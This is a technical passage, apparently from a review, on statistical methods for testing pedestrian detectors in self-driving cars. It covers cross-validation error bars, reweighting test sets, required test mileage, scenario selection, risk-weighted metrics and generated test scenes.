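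var = a₁/n + a₂(n/K − 1)/n + a₃(n − n/K)/n

Here a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual calculation keeps only a₁/n. The covariances are typically positive, so the error bar is too short.

One simulation used 90 examples and 1,000 input variables, only four of which mattered. Confidence intervals from cross-validation should have missed the true error 10 per cent of the time but missed it 31 per cent. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss at the intended rate. This correction cannot be calculated from a single run of cross-validation, because one run does not allow an unbiased estimate of the variance.

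Nested cross-validation, the method that the team proposes, measures how far ordinary cross-validation tends to be off:

1. Set one fold aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining folds to get an estimated error.
3. Train a model on all the remaining folds and measure its error on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the two figures, then subtract the part due to the limited size of the fold set aside.
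5. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, and average the results.

The average estimates the squared error of the cross-validation result, and its square root replaces the usual error bar. In the team's main experiment on data like that in the first simulation, the usual intervals missed the trained model's true error 28 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the nested intervals, which were about 1.5 times as wide.

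With five folds, the published procedure requires 25 training runs for each random division of the data. The experiments used 200 divisions, so repeating them with a detector would mean training it 5,000 times. For driving data, the random divisions would also have to keep related drives together.

Nested cross-validation also doesn't help when a slice contains no failures. If all 12 night scenes are successes, every error in the slice is zero, so both the usual and the nested interval have zero width. The upper bound of 22 per cent on the failure rate is more informative here, though it is approximate because the five training sets overlap.

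### When the test mix differs from the road

Test sets often contain dangerous scenes in greater proportion than the road does, because developers collect them on purpose. The raw miss rate then describes the test set's mix of scenes. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, correct for this by weighting each test error:

weighted error = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · errorᵢ, where w(x) = p_road(x) / p_data(x)

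Each scene's weight is the frequency of its condition on the road divided by the frequency of that condition in the data. Suppose a test set has 200 night step-outs, of which the detector misses 20, and 800 ordinary scenes, of which it misses eight. The raw miss rate is 2.8 per cent. If step-outs make up 1.2 per cent of scenes on the road, each one gets a weight of 0.012 / 0.2 = 0.06, and each ordinary scene gets 0.988 / 0.8 = 1.235. The weighted miss rate is 1.1 per cent.

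The correction works because averaging over the data multiplies each weight by p_data, which cancels the denominator and leaves the road frequency. Sugiyama and colleagues prove that, when each fold holds a single example, weighted cross-validation gives an unbiased error estimate for a model trained on one example fewer than the full set. When they used cross-validation to choose a model setting in a small simulated regression problem, the average test error was 0.077 with the weighted version and 0.356 with the ordinary version. The best possible choice gave 0.069.

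The proof requires the true frequency ratio, which developers usually have to estimate. It also requires that the same input has the same correct answer on the road and in the data. If a condition occurs on the road but never in the data, the ratio is infinite and no weight can make up for the missing scenes.

Large weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is roughly (Σw)² / Σw². If the service moves to a nightlife district where step-outs are ten times as common as in the 1,000 drives, the 12 night drives get a weight of 10 each and the others about 0.89. The effective sample size then falls to about 504 drives.

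Developers should still report the miss rate for the slice itself, since the overall rate of 1.1 per cent in the first example includes a 10 per cent miss rate on step-outs.

### Reporting the worst of many slices

Testing many slices makes the worst one look worse than it is. Suppose a detector misses exactly 5 per cent of pedestrians in every condition, and the developers test 50 slices with 20 independent scenes each. On average, each slice will show one miss. The chance that at least one slice shows three or more misses is 98 per cent, and the chance that at least one shows four or more is 55 per cent. The worst slice will therefore probably appear to have a miss rate of 15 or 20 per cent by chance alone.

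If the developers add training data for that slice and then test on 20 fresh scenes, they should expect about one miss even if the new data did nothing, so the fix will appear to have worked. A fairer check is to run the old and new models on the same fresh scenes.

The opposite error is to give each slice its own 95 per cent bound and then claim that all 50 bounds hold. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted 5 per cent error by the number of slices. With 50 slices, each bound is allowed 0.1 per cent, and 12 clean scenes in a slice then support only an upper bound of 44 per cent on the miss rate. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 in every slice, the developers would need 6,905 clean scenes in each. They should therefore name the few most important slices in advance and treat the rest as a search for problems.

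Repeating a test until the detector passes has a similar effect. A detector with a true miss rate of 5 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 59 scenes in a row. If the developers run a second set of 59 after a failure, the chance of passing at least once rises to 9.5 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues make the same point about extending a road test that has gone badly. Sequential tests avoid the problem because their rules allow for repeated looks at the data, but they seldom shorten the minimum test.

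### How far a vehicle would have to drive

The same arithmetic leads to enormous distances when applied to whole vehicles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If R is the probability of getting through a mile without a failure, then n clean miles show this reliability with confidence

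C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

This is the earlier bound with miles in place of scenes. They took human drivers in the United States in 2013 as the benchmark.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
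| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the benchmark, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before release. A large commercial fleet can drive much farther, but only once the public is exposed to it, and its software may change during that time.

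The engineer Peter Bishop objected that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) estimates that a test based on crashes would take about 1 million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. This is far more practical, but the estimate depends on completing the test without a crash, and Google's fleet had already had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million autonomous miles. It also depends on self-driving cars having the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as human drivers.

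The required distance also depends on the confidence level. According to Kalra and Paddock, the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent for components. At that level, a tester could show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with 693 scenes without a miss instead of 2,995, but a detector that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass half the time.

### Whether scene tests need less driving

The usual reply to the mileage argument is that testers should go straight to the dangerous scenes and skip the uneventful miles. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended developing scenario tests and simulation. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) describes scenario-based assessment as the dominant response to their result.

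For perception, the reply relies on splitting the risk into two parts:

misses per mile = (dangerous scenes per mile) × (probability of a miss in such a scene)

Suppose pedestrians step out at night once every 1,000 miles, and the tester wants to show less than one miss per million miles. Testing by driving alone requires about 3 million miles without a miss, which would include about 3,000 step-outs. Testing on scenes means showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, which also takes about 3,000 step-outs without a miss. Any saving therefore comes from obtaining the scenes more cheaply, for instance by staging them or finding them in existing recordings. The tester must also allow for uncertainty in both the miss rate and the frequency of step-outs. Setting each bound at 97.5 per cent confidence gives at least 95 per cent overall, but raises the number of scenes to 3,688. Estimating the frequency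 requires separate data.

Searching existing recordings is attractive because it requires no new driving. *Why Braking?* (2025) describes a method that extracts scenes in which the recording vehicle braked. The method finds real events that a test designer might not think of. However, it would miss scenes in which neither the driver nor the vehicle noticed a pedestrian, and those scenes are the most important for testing perception.

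Developers also replay old recordings through new software, a common practice in the industry according to Betschinske and colleagues. This way they don't have to drive again for each software version, as long as the sensors stay the same. A camera with a different resolution or mounting position would have recorded different images. Old recordings also become less relevant as traffic changes. If the developers choose whichever version does best on the same 12 scenes, they are using their test set as a validation set, and the 22 per cent bound no longer applies.

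Redundant sensors can also reduce the number of test scenes needed if their misses are independent, but independence is least plausible in scenes where a parked van hides a pedestrian from both sensors at once. If a camera and a LiDAR unit each miss at most 3.16 per cent of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person at most once in 1,000 times. About 115 scenes without a miss for each sensor would be enough to show this with 95 per cent confidence overall.

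Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, question whether scenario tests are always more efficient. The answer depends on where the faults are. Suppose testers have 1,000 tests to spend and 100 types of scene, and a fault appears in 5 per cent of scenes of one type. If they run ten tests on each type, they have a 40 per cent chance of finding the fault. If they sample scenes at the frequency at which they occur on the road, the result depends on how common the type is:

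| Share of road scenes belonging to the faulty type | Chance of finding the fault with ten tests per type | Chance with 1,000 scenes sampled as on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | Over 99.9% |

Spreading tests evenly across types works better for rare types, and drawing them from ordinary driving works better for common ones. Finding more faults does not necessarily make a vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. This argument has limits for safety-critical scenes, because a rare fault may still kill someone.

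Zhao and colleagues estimate risk on the road from scenario results by multiplying the failure rate for each type of scene by its share of road scenes and adding up the products. A regulator who has only a list of passed scenarios, without those shares, therefore cannot tell how much risk remains. Coverage targets also do not provide an estimate of how often the vehicle will fail, because they record only which conditions the testers tried.

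If the scenes come from a simulator, its bias adds uncertainty that more runs cannot remove. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, 17 of 500 road scenes end in a near miss (3.4 per cent), against 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The simulator fails their requirement that the two rates agree to within two percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Improving the simulator is enough to meet the requirement, even though doubling the number of simulated runs is not. This check is weak for rare failures because a small road sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that never produces them would seem to agree perfectly with the road.

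Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving, including scenario tests and replayed recordings, and found that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Testers need road driving to learn how often each kind of scene occurs and to find kinds they have not thought of. Even a large number of drives can miss some kinds. If a kind of dangerous scene occurs on average in one drive in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 drives will include no example of it.

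## Choosing recorded scenes that cover dangerous conditions

A set of 1,000 ordinary drives may well contain no example of a rare danger, so developers search larger archives for dangerous scenes and add them to the test set. The conclusions they can draw from such a test depend on how they define the dangers, how they find recordings of them, and whether they report which ones they could not find.

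### From a hazard list to a test set

Suppose the developers in the running example start with a list of hazards that includes "pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle at night". To turn this entry into a slice, they need a rule that two people would apply in the same way, because with a vaguer rule the size of the slice would depend on who tags the scenes. The rule might require that the sun is below the horizon and that a pedestrian enters the recording vehicle's lane less than two seconds after a parked vehicle hid at least half of their body.

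Next the developers tag the archive. The time and position of each recording give the height of the sun, and LiDAR tracks show who came out from behind what. Automatic tagging will include some wrong drives and miss some right ones, so people should check samples of both tagged and untagged drives. The developers then decide how many independent drives each slice needs, choose them from the archive, and keep drives from the same street in the same fold.

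Finally, the testers report which conditions the recorded scenes don't cover. Of the 12 night scenes, nine might be dry, three wet and none foggy. If the operational design domain includes fog, the results table needs a row for fog showing zero scenes, because readers will not notice if the row is missing. The developers can then record more drives, stage or simulate foggy scenes, or take fog out of the domain.

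### What counts as a corner case

Engineers often call the scenes they are looking for corner cases, but they disagree about what the term means. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, compare an older set of definitions, based on examples, with their own, based on the training data. The older definitions sort corner cases by level:

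| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A pedestrian jumps out from behind a car |
| Scene | A familiar object in an unusual place |
| Object | An unfamiliar animal in front of the car |
| Domain | Fog, rain or an unfamiliar location |
| Pixel | Overexposure across much of the image |

Under the newer definition, an input x with correct label y is a corner case if

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

where P_D is the distribution of the training data. A semantic corner case is a new kind of object in an otherwise familiar image. In a covariate corner case the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, as it does in fog.

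A scene can count as a corner case under one approach but not the other. One of the older taxonomies lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that the BMW and Daimler systems that take over driving from a human operate only in traffic jams. The pedestrian who steps out at night is a corner case by the scenario definition, but stops being one by the data definition once the training set contains enough similar scenes.

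A definition that changes with every retraining is useful for deciding what to record next but is a poor basis for a fixed safety test, because a pedestrian who steps into the road is in just as much danger after the model has trained on similar scenes.

Unfamiliar data may also do little harm to a model's performance. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to street images and measured how well their method could tell them from clear ones. The method rated a foggy image as less familiar than a clear one 68 per cent of the time in the lightest fog and 98.5 per cent in the thickest, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One model's pixel-labelling score fell from 75.8 in the lightest fog to 68.5 in the thickest, so the fog that was easiest to recognise also lowered the score most. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only three levels of fog.

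### Covering pairs of conditions

Dangers often combine, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three conditions with two values each give eight combinations, but four scenes are enough to include every pair of values:

| Scene | Light | View of the pedestrian | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Dry |
| 2 | Day | Blocked by a van | Wet |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Wet |
| 4 | Night | Blocked by a van | Dry |

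Any two columns contain each of the four possible pairs of values once. The reduction in scenes grows with the number of conditions, because each scene covers many pairs at once. Ten conditions with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen scenes cover every pair.

The four scenes in the table do not include a wet night with a van in the way. If the detector fails only when all three conditions occur together, this test will not find the fault. One scene per pair also gives very little evidence about the miss rate. The developers would need 236 scenes, 59 for each row, all without a miss, to support a miss rate below 5 per cent for every pair. Doing the same for all eight combinations would take 472.

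### How RISC ranks frames

Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, describes a protocol that runs from the hazard list to the final report. Hüger works at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, and RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. A language model suggests hazards, engineers review them and turn them into slices, and a program scores every frame so that people can inspect the highest-scoring ones. Each slice i has a weight

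wᵢ ∝ severityᵢ × exposureᵢ × (1 / detectabilityᵢ) × overrelianceᵢ

Severity is how bad the result of a miss could be, and exposure is how plausible the condition is in the operational design domain. The weight rises as the condition becomes harder to detect. Overreliance is the risk that a good average score leads people to trust the system too much. The score of a frame x is

r(x) = Σ wᵢ zᵢ(x) + λ u(x)

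where zᵢ(x) is 1 if the frame belongs to slice i and 0 if it does not. The optional term u(x) can add evidence such as poor image quality or disagreement between models, and λ sets how much it counts.

Hüger tried this on 1,000 front-camera frames from the ZOD dataset. GPT-5.5 Thinking proposed the slices, and six remained after a manual review. A slice for people at crosswalks was dropped because no simple signal could identify it reliably. Hüger tagged frames for night, blur and glare using image statistics such as brightness, and for the other slices using the output of YOLOv8n, the same small detector that was under test. He then compared the 200 highest-scoring frames with 200 random frames and 200 picked by simple hand-written rules.

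| Slice | Weight | Share of all 1,000 frames | Share of random 200 | Share of top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian close to or overlapping a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

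In the main result, 98.5 per cent of the top 200 frames belonged to at least one slice and contained at least one missed pedestrian, compared with 34.0 per cent of the random frames and 35.0 per cent of those chosen by hand-written rules. Weighting each such frame by its risk score gave 27.81 per cent for the top 200 and 7.56 per cent for the random frames.

### What the 98.5 per cent measures

Of the top 200 frames, 197 (98.5 per cent) gave the engineers a relevant failure to study. This figure does not measure how often the detector fails on the road, because the protocol picked those frames for their difficulty. The same detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the top 200 (87.3 per cent) than in the random frames (95.5 per cent). Hüger also warns against reading the results as estimates of robustness.

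Much of the gain comes from how the measure works. A frame can count only if it belongs to a slice, and 634 of the 1,000 frames belong to none, so random samples could average at most 36.6 per cent, even if every frame in a slice contained a miss. If the random sample had the expected share of frames from slices, about 93 per cent of those frames contained a miss. Picking 200 frames at random from the 366 in a slice would then also have yielded about 93 per cent, so the weights and the ranking would account for only five or six points of the gain.

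The weak detector also made failures easy to find, because a detector that misses 95.5 per cent of annotated pedestrians fails on nearly every frame with people in it. The frames tagged for small pedestrians in the top 200 had about 13 annotated people each. Even a detector that missed only 5 per cent of pedestrians, independently of each other, would miss someone in about half of them. A better trial of the ranking would use a detector good enough for a vehicle and count only the missed pedestrians near the vehicle's path.

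The night slice contained two frames. Both ranked in the top 200, so the share of night frames rose fivefold, but the selection added no evidence about performance at night. Even if the detector had found everyone in both frames, its miss rate at night could plausibly have been as high as 78 per cent.

None of the three glare frames was in the top 200, probably because a frame with only glare scores 0.11, while 249 frames with a small pedestrian scored at least 0.15. Hüger had also given glare a lower weight because it was rare in the 1,000 frames. This weighting is flawed because it gives less attention to conditions that the data lacks. Hüger suggests giving each slice a quota in future work, and the protocol already requires a warning beside any result from a slice with too few examples. A quota would have helped with glare, but covering night driving requires new recordings.

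Using the detector to pick its own test scenes creates a more serious problem. If it misses the only pedestrian in a frame, the frame gets no tag for a small, crowded or partly hidden pedestrian. By day, such a frame may well score zero, and then nobody will look at it, so the search is most likely to overlook the worst failures. This also helps explain the lower miss rate in the top 200, which favoured frames where the detector had found someone. Developers can avoid the problem by tagging with a different sensor or with human annotations. They should also inspect a random sample of the frames that score zero.

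### Labelling coverage automatically

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) reports that human tagging is slow, at 10 to 15 minutes per scene. It presents a tool, built by a team from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, that estimates which dangerous situations a collection of drives contains. The tool uses a list of traffic conflicts from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, and covers 68 types, such as a vehicle turning across another's path.

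A mostly automatic annotator labelled 10,000 of 90,000 scenes from Nuro's fleet. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, was trained on 8,000 of these and then labelled the 80,000 scenes that the annotator had not. SCOUT, a much smaller network, learned to reproduce these labels from features that the vehicle's perception software had already computed. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the vision-language model.

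On 2,000 held-out scenes, the vision-language model had an F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT had 0.80. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. Yildiz and colleagues treat the reference labels as human-made, but the annotator was mostly automatic, so the scores largely measure how well one program agrees with another. The scores are also averages over four broad groups of conflicts, so SCOUT could fail on a rare type with little effect on its score. All four groups describe the paths of vehicles, and a pedestrian who steps into the road does not clearly fit any of them.

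When a slice is rare, even a fairly accurate tool can tag as many false scenes as real ones. Suppose a tool finds 79 per cent of the night step-outs, SCOUT's average recall, and wrongly tags 1 per cent of the other drives. In the 1,000 drives, it would tag about nine of the 12 real scenes and ten false ones. Someone would have to watch all 19 before the developers could report the slice's coverage.

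### Long-tail datasets

Research groups have recently published large collections of rare scenes, which they call long-tail datasets. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Waymo with 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. The team searched driving logs with a language model and with rules based on automatic labels for objects, tracks and maps, then sorted the results into 11 categories. The rules for the pedestrian category include people who cross while an obstacle or bad weather makes them hard to see.

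In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers accepted about 30 per cent of those miles, or 0.03 per cent of the original distance.

Waymo's labels describe how the vehicle should drive. Trained raters found the critical moment in a scene and scored three possible paths for the next five seconds on a scale from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a safety fault and one for needless braking. The dataset has no boxes around pedestrians, so testers must add them before they can measure a miss rate. Xu and colleagues told the raters to choose a moment when the vehicle had already begun to react, but a detector test has to start timing earlier, when the pedestrian first becomes visible.

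*nuReasoning*, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the self-driving company Motional, is larger, with 20,000 clips. To select them, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the difficulty of more than 100,000 candidate clips from 1 to 10. Human experts then reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72 per cent of them. Only about 80 of the final clips (0.4 per cent) scored 9 or 10, the range for extremely rare and critical events.

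An unusual event counted only if it changed the vehicle's behaviour, for instance by making it brake. This rule excludes harmless oddities but, like a search based on braking, it also excludes pedestrians whom nobody noticed. The 3D boxes come from Motional's offline perception software, which can combine LiDAR data from many frames and so probably detects more than the software in the vehicle. If it misses a person, however, that person has no box, and a detector that also misses them loses no points. Work zones make up a large share of the clips, so a model's average score over the dataset partly reflects how well it handles roadworks.

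Searches based on recorded movements can also miss dangerous scenes. A common rule flags a scene when the time to collision, the time until two objects would meet at their current velocities, falls below a threshold. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* that such rules miss dangers involving hidden objects or several road users. They instead trained a model to predict a risk score, and on one dataset it ranked a hazardous scene above a harmless one about 79 per cent of the time. However, the model still needs a recorded track for every road user involved.

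Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* that the main problem in rare scenes is now decision-making rather than perception. Their dataset has 1,000 scenarios that include night driving, bad weather and accidents. Because it scores the path a model plans from camera images, it cannot show whether a bad path came from a poor decision or from a failure to detect an obstacle, so it cannot confirm their claim or rule it out.

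### Weighting errors by danger

Ordinary scores count every missed object equally, even when the scenes are well chosen. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) proposes reporting recall separately for each level of collision risk, so that detecting a distant car does not offset missing one just ahead.

An object's distance from the car is the simplest guide to the risk it poses. In *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz propose calculating average precision separately for objects in different distance ranges, divided by braking distance. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 93 metres to stop from 130 km/h, 55 from 100 km/h and 14 from 50 km/h. These figures exclude reaction time, and a one-second delay would add 36 metres at 130 km/h. Most of the six public datasets that Diviš and colleagues examined had few annotated objects far enough away to test a motorway system.

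Other metrics also consider where objects are heading. *EPSM* (2025) weights a missed object by the time to collision and the severity of the crash that could follow. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, combine three quantities: the object's current distance d, the closest distance r at which it will pass if nothing changes, and the time t until then. Each has a limit, D, R or T, beyond which it adds nothing. For distance the weight is

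κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d/D)²)

and κ_r and κ_t work the same way. The total weight of the object is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

With limits of 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second, a pedestrian 15 metres ahead who steps into the car's path has a weight of almost 1. Someone 18 metres away whose distance from the car is growing has a weight of 0.19, so missing them counts about a fifth as much. But a person standing still on the pavement, 15 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, has a weight above 0.99. The formula gives a total close to 1 if any of its three parts is high, so it barely distinguishes people in the road from people beside it.

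Ceccarelli and Montecchi used these weights to recalculate average precision for nine detectors finding cars in nuScenes. In one setting, the detector with the best ordinary score fell to fourth place:

| Detector | Average precision | Rank | Weighted average precision | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REG1.6 | 0.874 | 1 | 0.8837 | 4 |
| SSNREG | 0.872 | 2 | 0.8912 | 1 |
| REG400 | 0.870 | 3 | 0.8839 | 2 |
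| REGSEC | 0.863 | 4 | 0.8838 | 3 |

The case is real, but it makes the method look better because it comes from the settings that changed the ranking most. The differences are also small, and second, third and fourth place are practically tied. Across 1,500 combinations of limits, the ranking changed in 567 when a detection had to lie within half a metre of the true position, and in 1,425 when it had to lie within 4 metres. A developer who chose the limits after seeing the results could often determine the winner. In a comparison by Volk and colleagues, the safety score ranked four sets of results in the same order as precision, but with larger gaps between them.

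A more direct approach is to measure how an error changes the vehicle's plan. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tests metrics that compare the plan made from the detector's output with a reference plan, which the same planner makes from the true objects. A missed object that leaves the plan unchanged doesn't affect the score. This can hide a dangerous fault, for example if the detector misses a pedestrian while the car is already braking for a red light. The score also depends on the planner, so developers have to rerun the test whenever they change it.

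## Generating dangerous scenes that were never recorded

If none of the 12 night scenes in the running example has fog, the developers have to add fog to a recording, generate a foggy scene by computer, or stage one on a track. They then need to know whether the detector would behave the same way in fog on a real road.

### Four sources of artificial scenes

The smallest intervention is to edit a recording. A tester can add fog to a camera image, paste in a pedestrian or remove a car, and the rest of the scene stays real. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) lists several learned tools for this, including LiDAR-EDIT, which changes the layout of objects in a point cloud. Errors tend to appear where the edit meets the original recording. A pasted pedestrian needs a plausible shadow and must block the laser beams that previously reached the surfaces behind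 it. If the pedestrian appears in the image but not in the LiDAR scan, the test measures how the model handles contradictory sensor data.

An edited recording also cannot respond to the vehicle under test. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the next frame still shows the view from the original position, and the driver behind may run into it. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that replaying recorded traffic inflated the collision rate but undercounted the collisions that the tested car caused.

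To move the viewpoint, testers need a 3D model of the scene. Gaussian splatting, a popular method, represents a street as soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. The tester can then steer the car along a new path, move other vehicles or insert pedestrians. The images get worse away from the recorded path because no camera saw the surfaces from there. *BoschDreams-7V* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes renders that tear into detached "floaters" when the viewpoint moves too far. Rendered LiDAR data can also be wrong at the edges of objects, where averaging the distances to a pedestrian and to the wall behind puts a point in the empty air between them. Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) uses the median distance instead when the average and the median differ by more than half a metre.

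Older simulators such as CARLA render the whole scene from 3D models made by artists. The tester can control everything, down to the moment a pedestrian steps out, but the lighting and sensor noise differ from those in real camera footage.

A video world model is a neural network trained on recorded driving to generate the next camera images, and sometimes LiDAR scans, from the previous ones. The tester steers it with a map, boxes for the road users, the car's movements and a text description of, say, the weather. It can generate scenes that were never recorded, but they may not match what the tester asked for. If a pedestrian is in the labels but not in the picture, the test counts a miss that isn't the detector's fault. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to check whether the requested objects appeared in the output of *M4World*, a world model from the delivery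 company Meituan. It found them in 90.6 per cent of generated image crops, compared with 95.4 per cent of crops from real video. The team also had to replace a standard technique for making the model follow instructions because it systematically shifted the LiDAR distances. Long videos can also drift away from the original scene.

On a test track, the sensors and the light are real. The tester controls the car's speed and when a dummy moves, and can repeat the run. But the dummy may look wrong, because it moves stiffly, may reflect radar differently from a human body, and stands out more on an empty track than on a crowded street. Track runs are also slow and expensive, so they are better for checking a few simulated results than for exploring thousands of variations. In mixed-reality tests, a physical vehicle responds to partly simulated surroundings. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the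 Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares perception across simulation, mixed reality and real runs.

### World models in industry

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive 3D scenes. Waymo's model produces camera and LiDAR data for rare events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

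Baidu, Bosch and Xiaomi presented systems that generate driving scenes in November 2026. *Apollo World* feeds generated camera and LiDAR data to the same software that drives Baidu's robotaxis, and its simulated road users react to the car. In one example, the robotaxi brakes for a two-wheeler that emerges in front of it, and the rider backs away. Bosch's model generates video for seven cameras at 10.85 frames per second each, just fast enough for cameras that run at 10 frames per second. It can also turn reports of failures in a fleet into edited test scenes. Like *Apollo World*, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) supplies generated scenes to its maker's driving software.

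These systems let developers test a complete driving system on scenes that no fleet has recorded, but the systems' own developers mostly measure how realistic and consistent the video looks. Zeng and Dong warn that better-looking video does not necessarily lead to safer driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) includes a more practical check, which replays the recorded human driver's path inside its world model. The path completed all 90 test events, so if a planner fails one of them, the reason is not that the event was impossible. However, the recorded path does not depend on the generated images, so this check would not reveal a badly drawn pedestrian.

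### Searching for failures

Most combinations of speeds and positions in a simulated scenario are harmless, so testers often use an algorithm to look for the dangerous ones. It runs a batch of scenarios, scores each by how close the car came to hitting someone, and makes the next batch by combining and changing the most dangerous ones.

Adaptive stress testing also accounts for how plausible a failure is. At each step of a simulated drive, a learning algorithm chooses small disturbances, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed or an error in a measured distance. Its reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so unusual disturbances earn less than ordinary ones. If the run ends without a crash, the algorithm receives a large penalty, which is smaller the closer the car came to crashing. The logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole sequence,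 so the algorithm gradually learns to find the most probable crashes.

Testers can also search for perception errors directly. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for errors that would make a planner crash while the perception score stayed high. They worked at the British company Five AI and tested two planners in five scenarios in CARLA. Their search had three steps:

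1. Hide each of the other vehicles from the planner for a whole run, and keep those whose absence leads to a crash.
2. Shorten the period for which the vehicle is hidden until the crash only just happens.
3. Restore some of the missing detections at random, add small position errors, and keep any change that raises the perception score while the planner still crashes.

In one left-turn scenario, the planner crashed after a single missed detection among 390. The average position error was 6 centimetres, and the perception score was 0.98 out of 1. Most of the errors the search found scored above the 99th percentile of a real detector's results on nuScenes, so a developer who looked only at the score would have mistaken them for some of the detector's best runs.

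Sadeghi and colleagues had first tuned the system so that it did not crash in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario. But 100 samples without a crash only support an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the crash rate. When the team made small random changes to the harmful errors, most crashes soon disappeared, which suggests that each crash depended on a narrow combination of errors. The search also altered the list of objects the planner receives, so it did not show that any sensor input would make a real detector produce those errors.

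### Why a found failure has no frequency

The number of failures a search finds depends on how well the search works. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to search the same emergency-braking scenario, in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. About 20 per cent of the tests ended in failure with one method and 60 per cent with another. Both methods tested the same driving software, so neither figure measures its failure rate.

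Knowing that a particular failure is plausible doesn't help much in estimating the probability of a crash either. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences of events that lead to a crash, and a search finds only some of them. A likely-looking sequence may add little to the total if almost no similar sequences also end in a crash, and thousands of less likely ones may together make up most of the risk. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that nobody can compute this total in practice for the errors they studied.

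Importance sampling does give a frequency, but the tester has to draw the scenes at random from known probabilities. The tester simulates the hazard more often than it occurs on the road and then reduces the weight of those runs to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ wᵢfᵢ, where wᵢ = p_road(xᵢ) / p_sim(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The weight is the same kind of frequency ratio used to correct for a test set with too many dangerous scenes.

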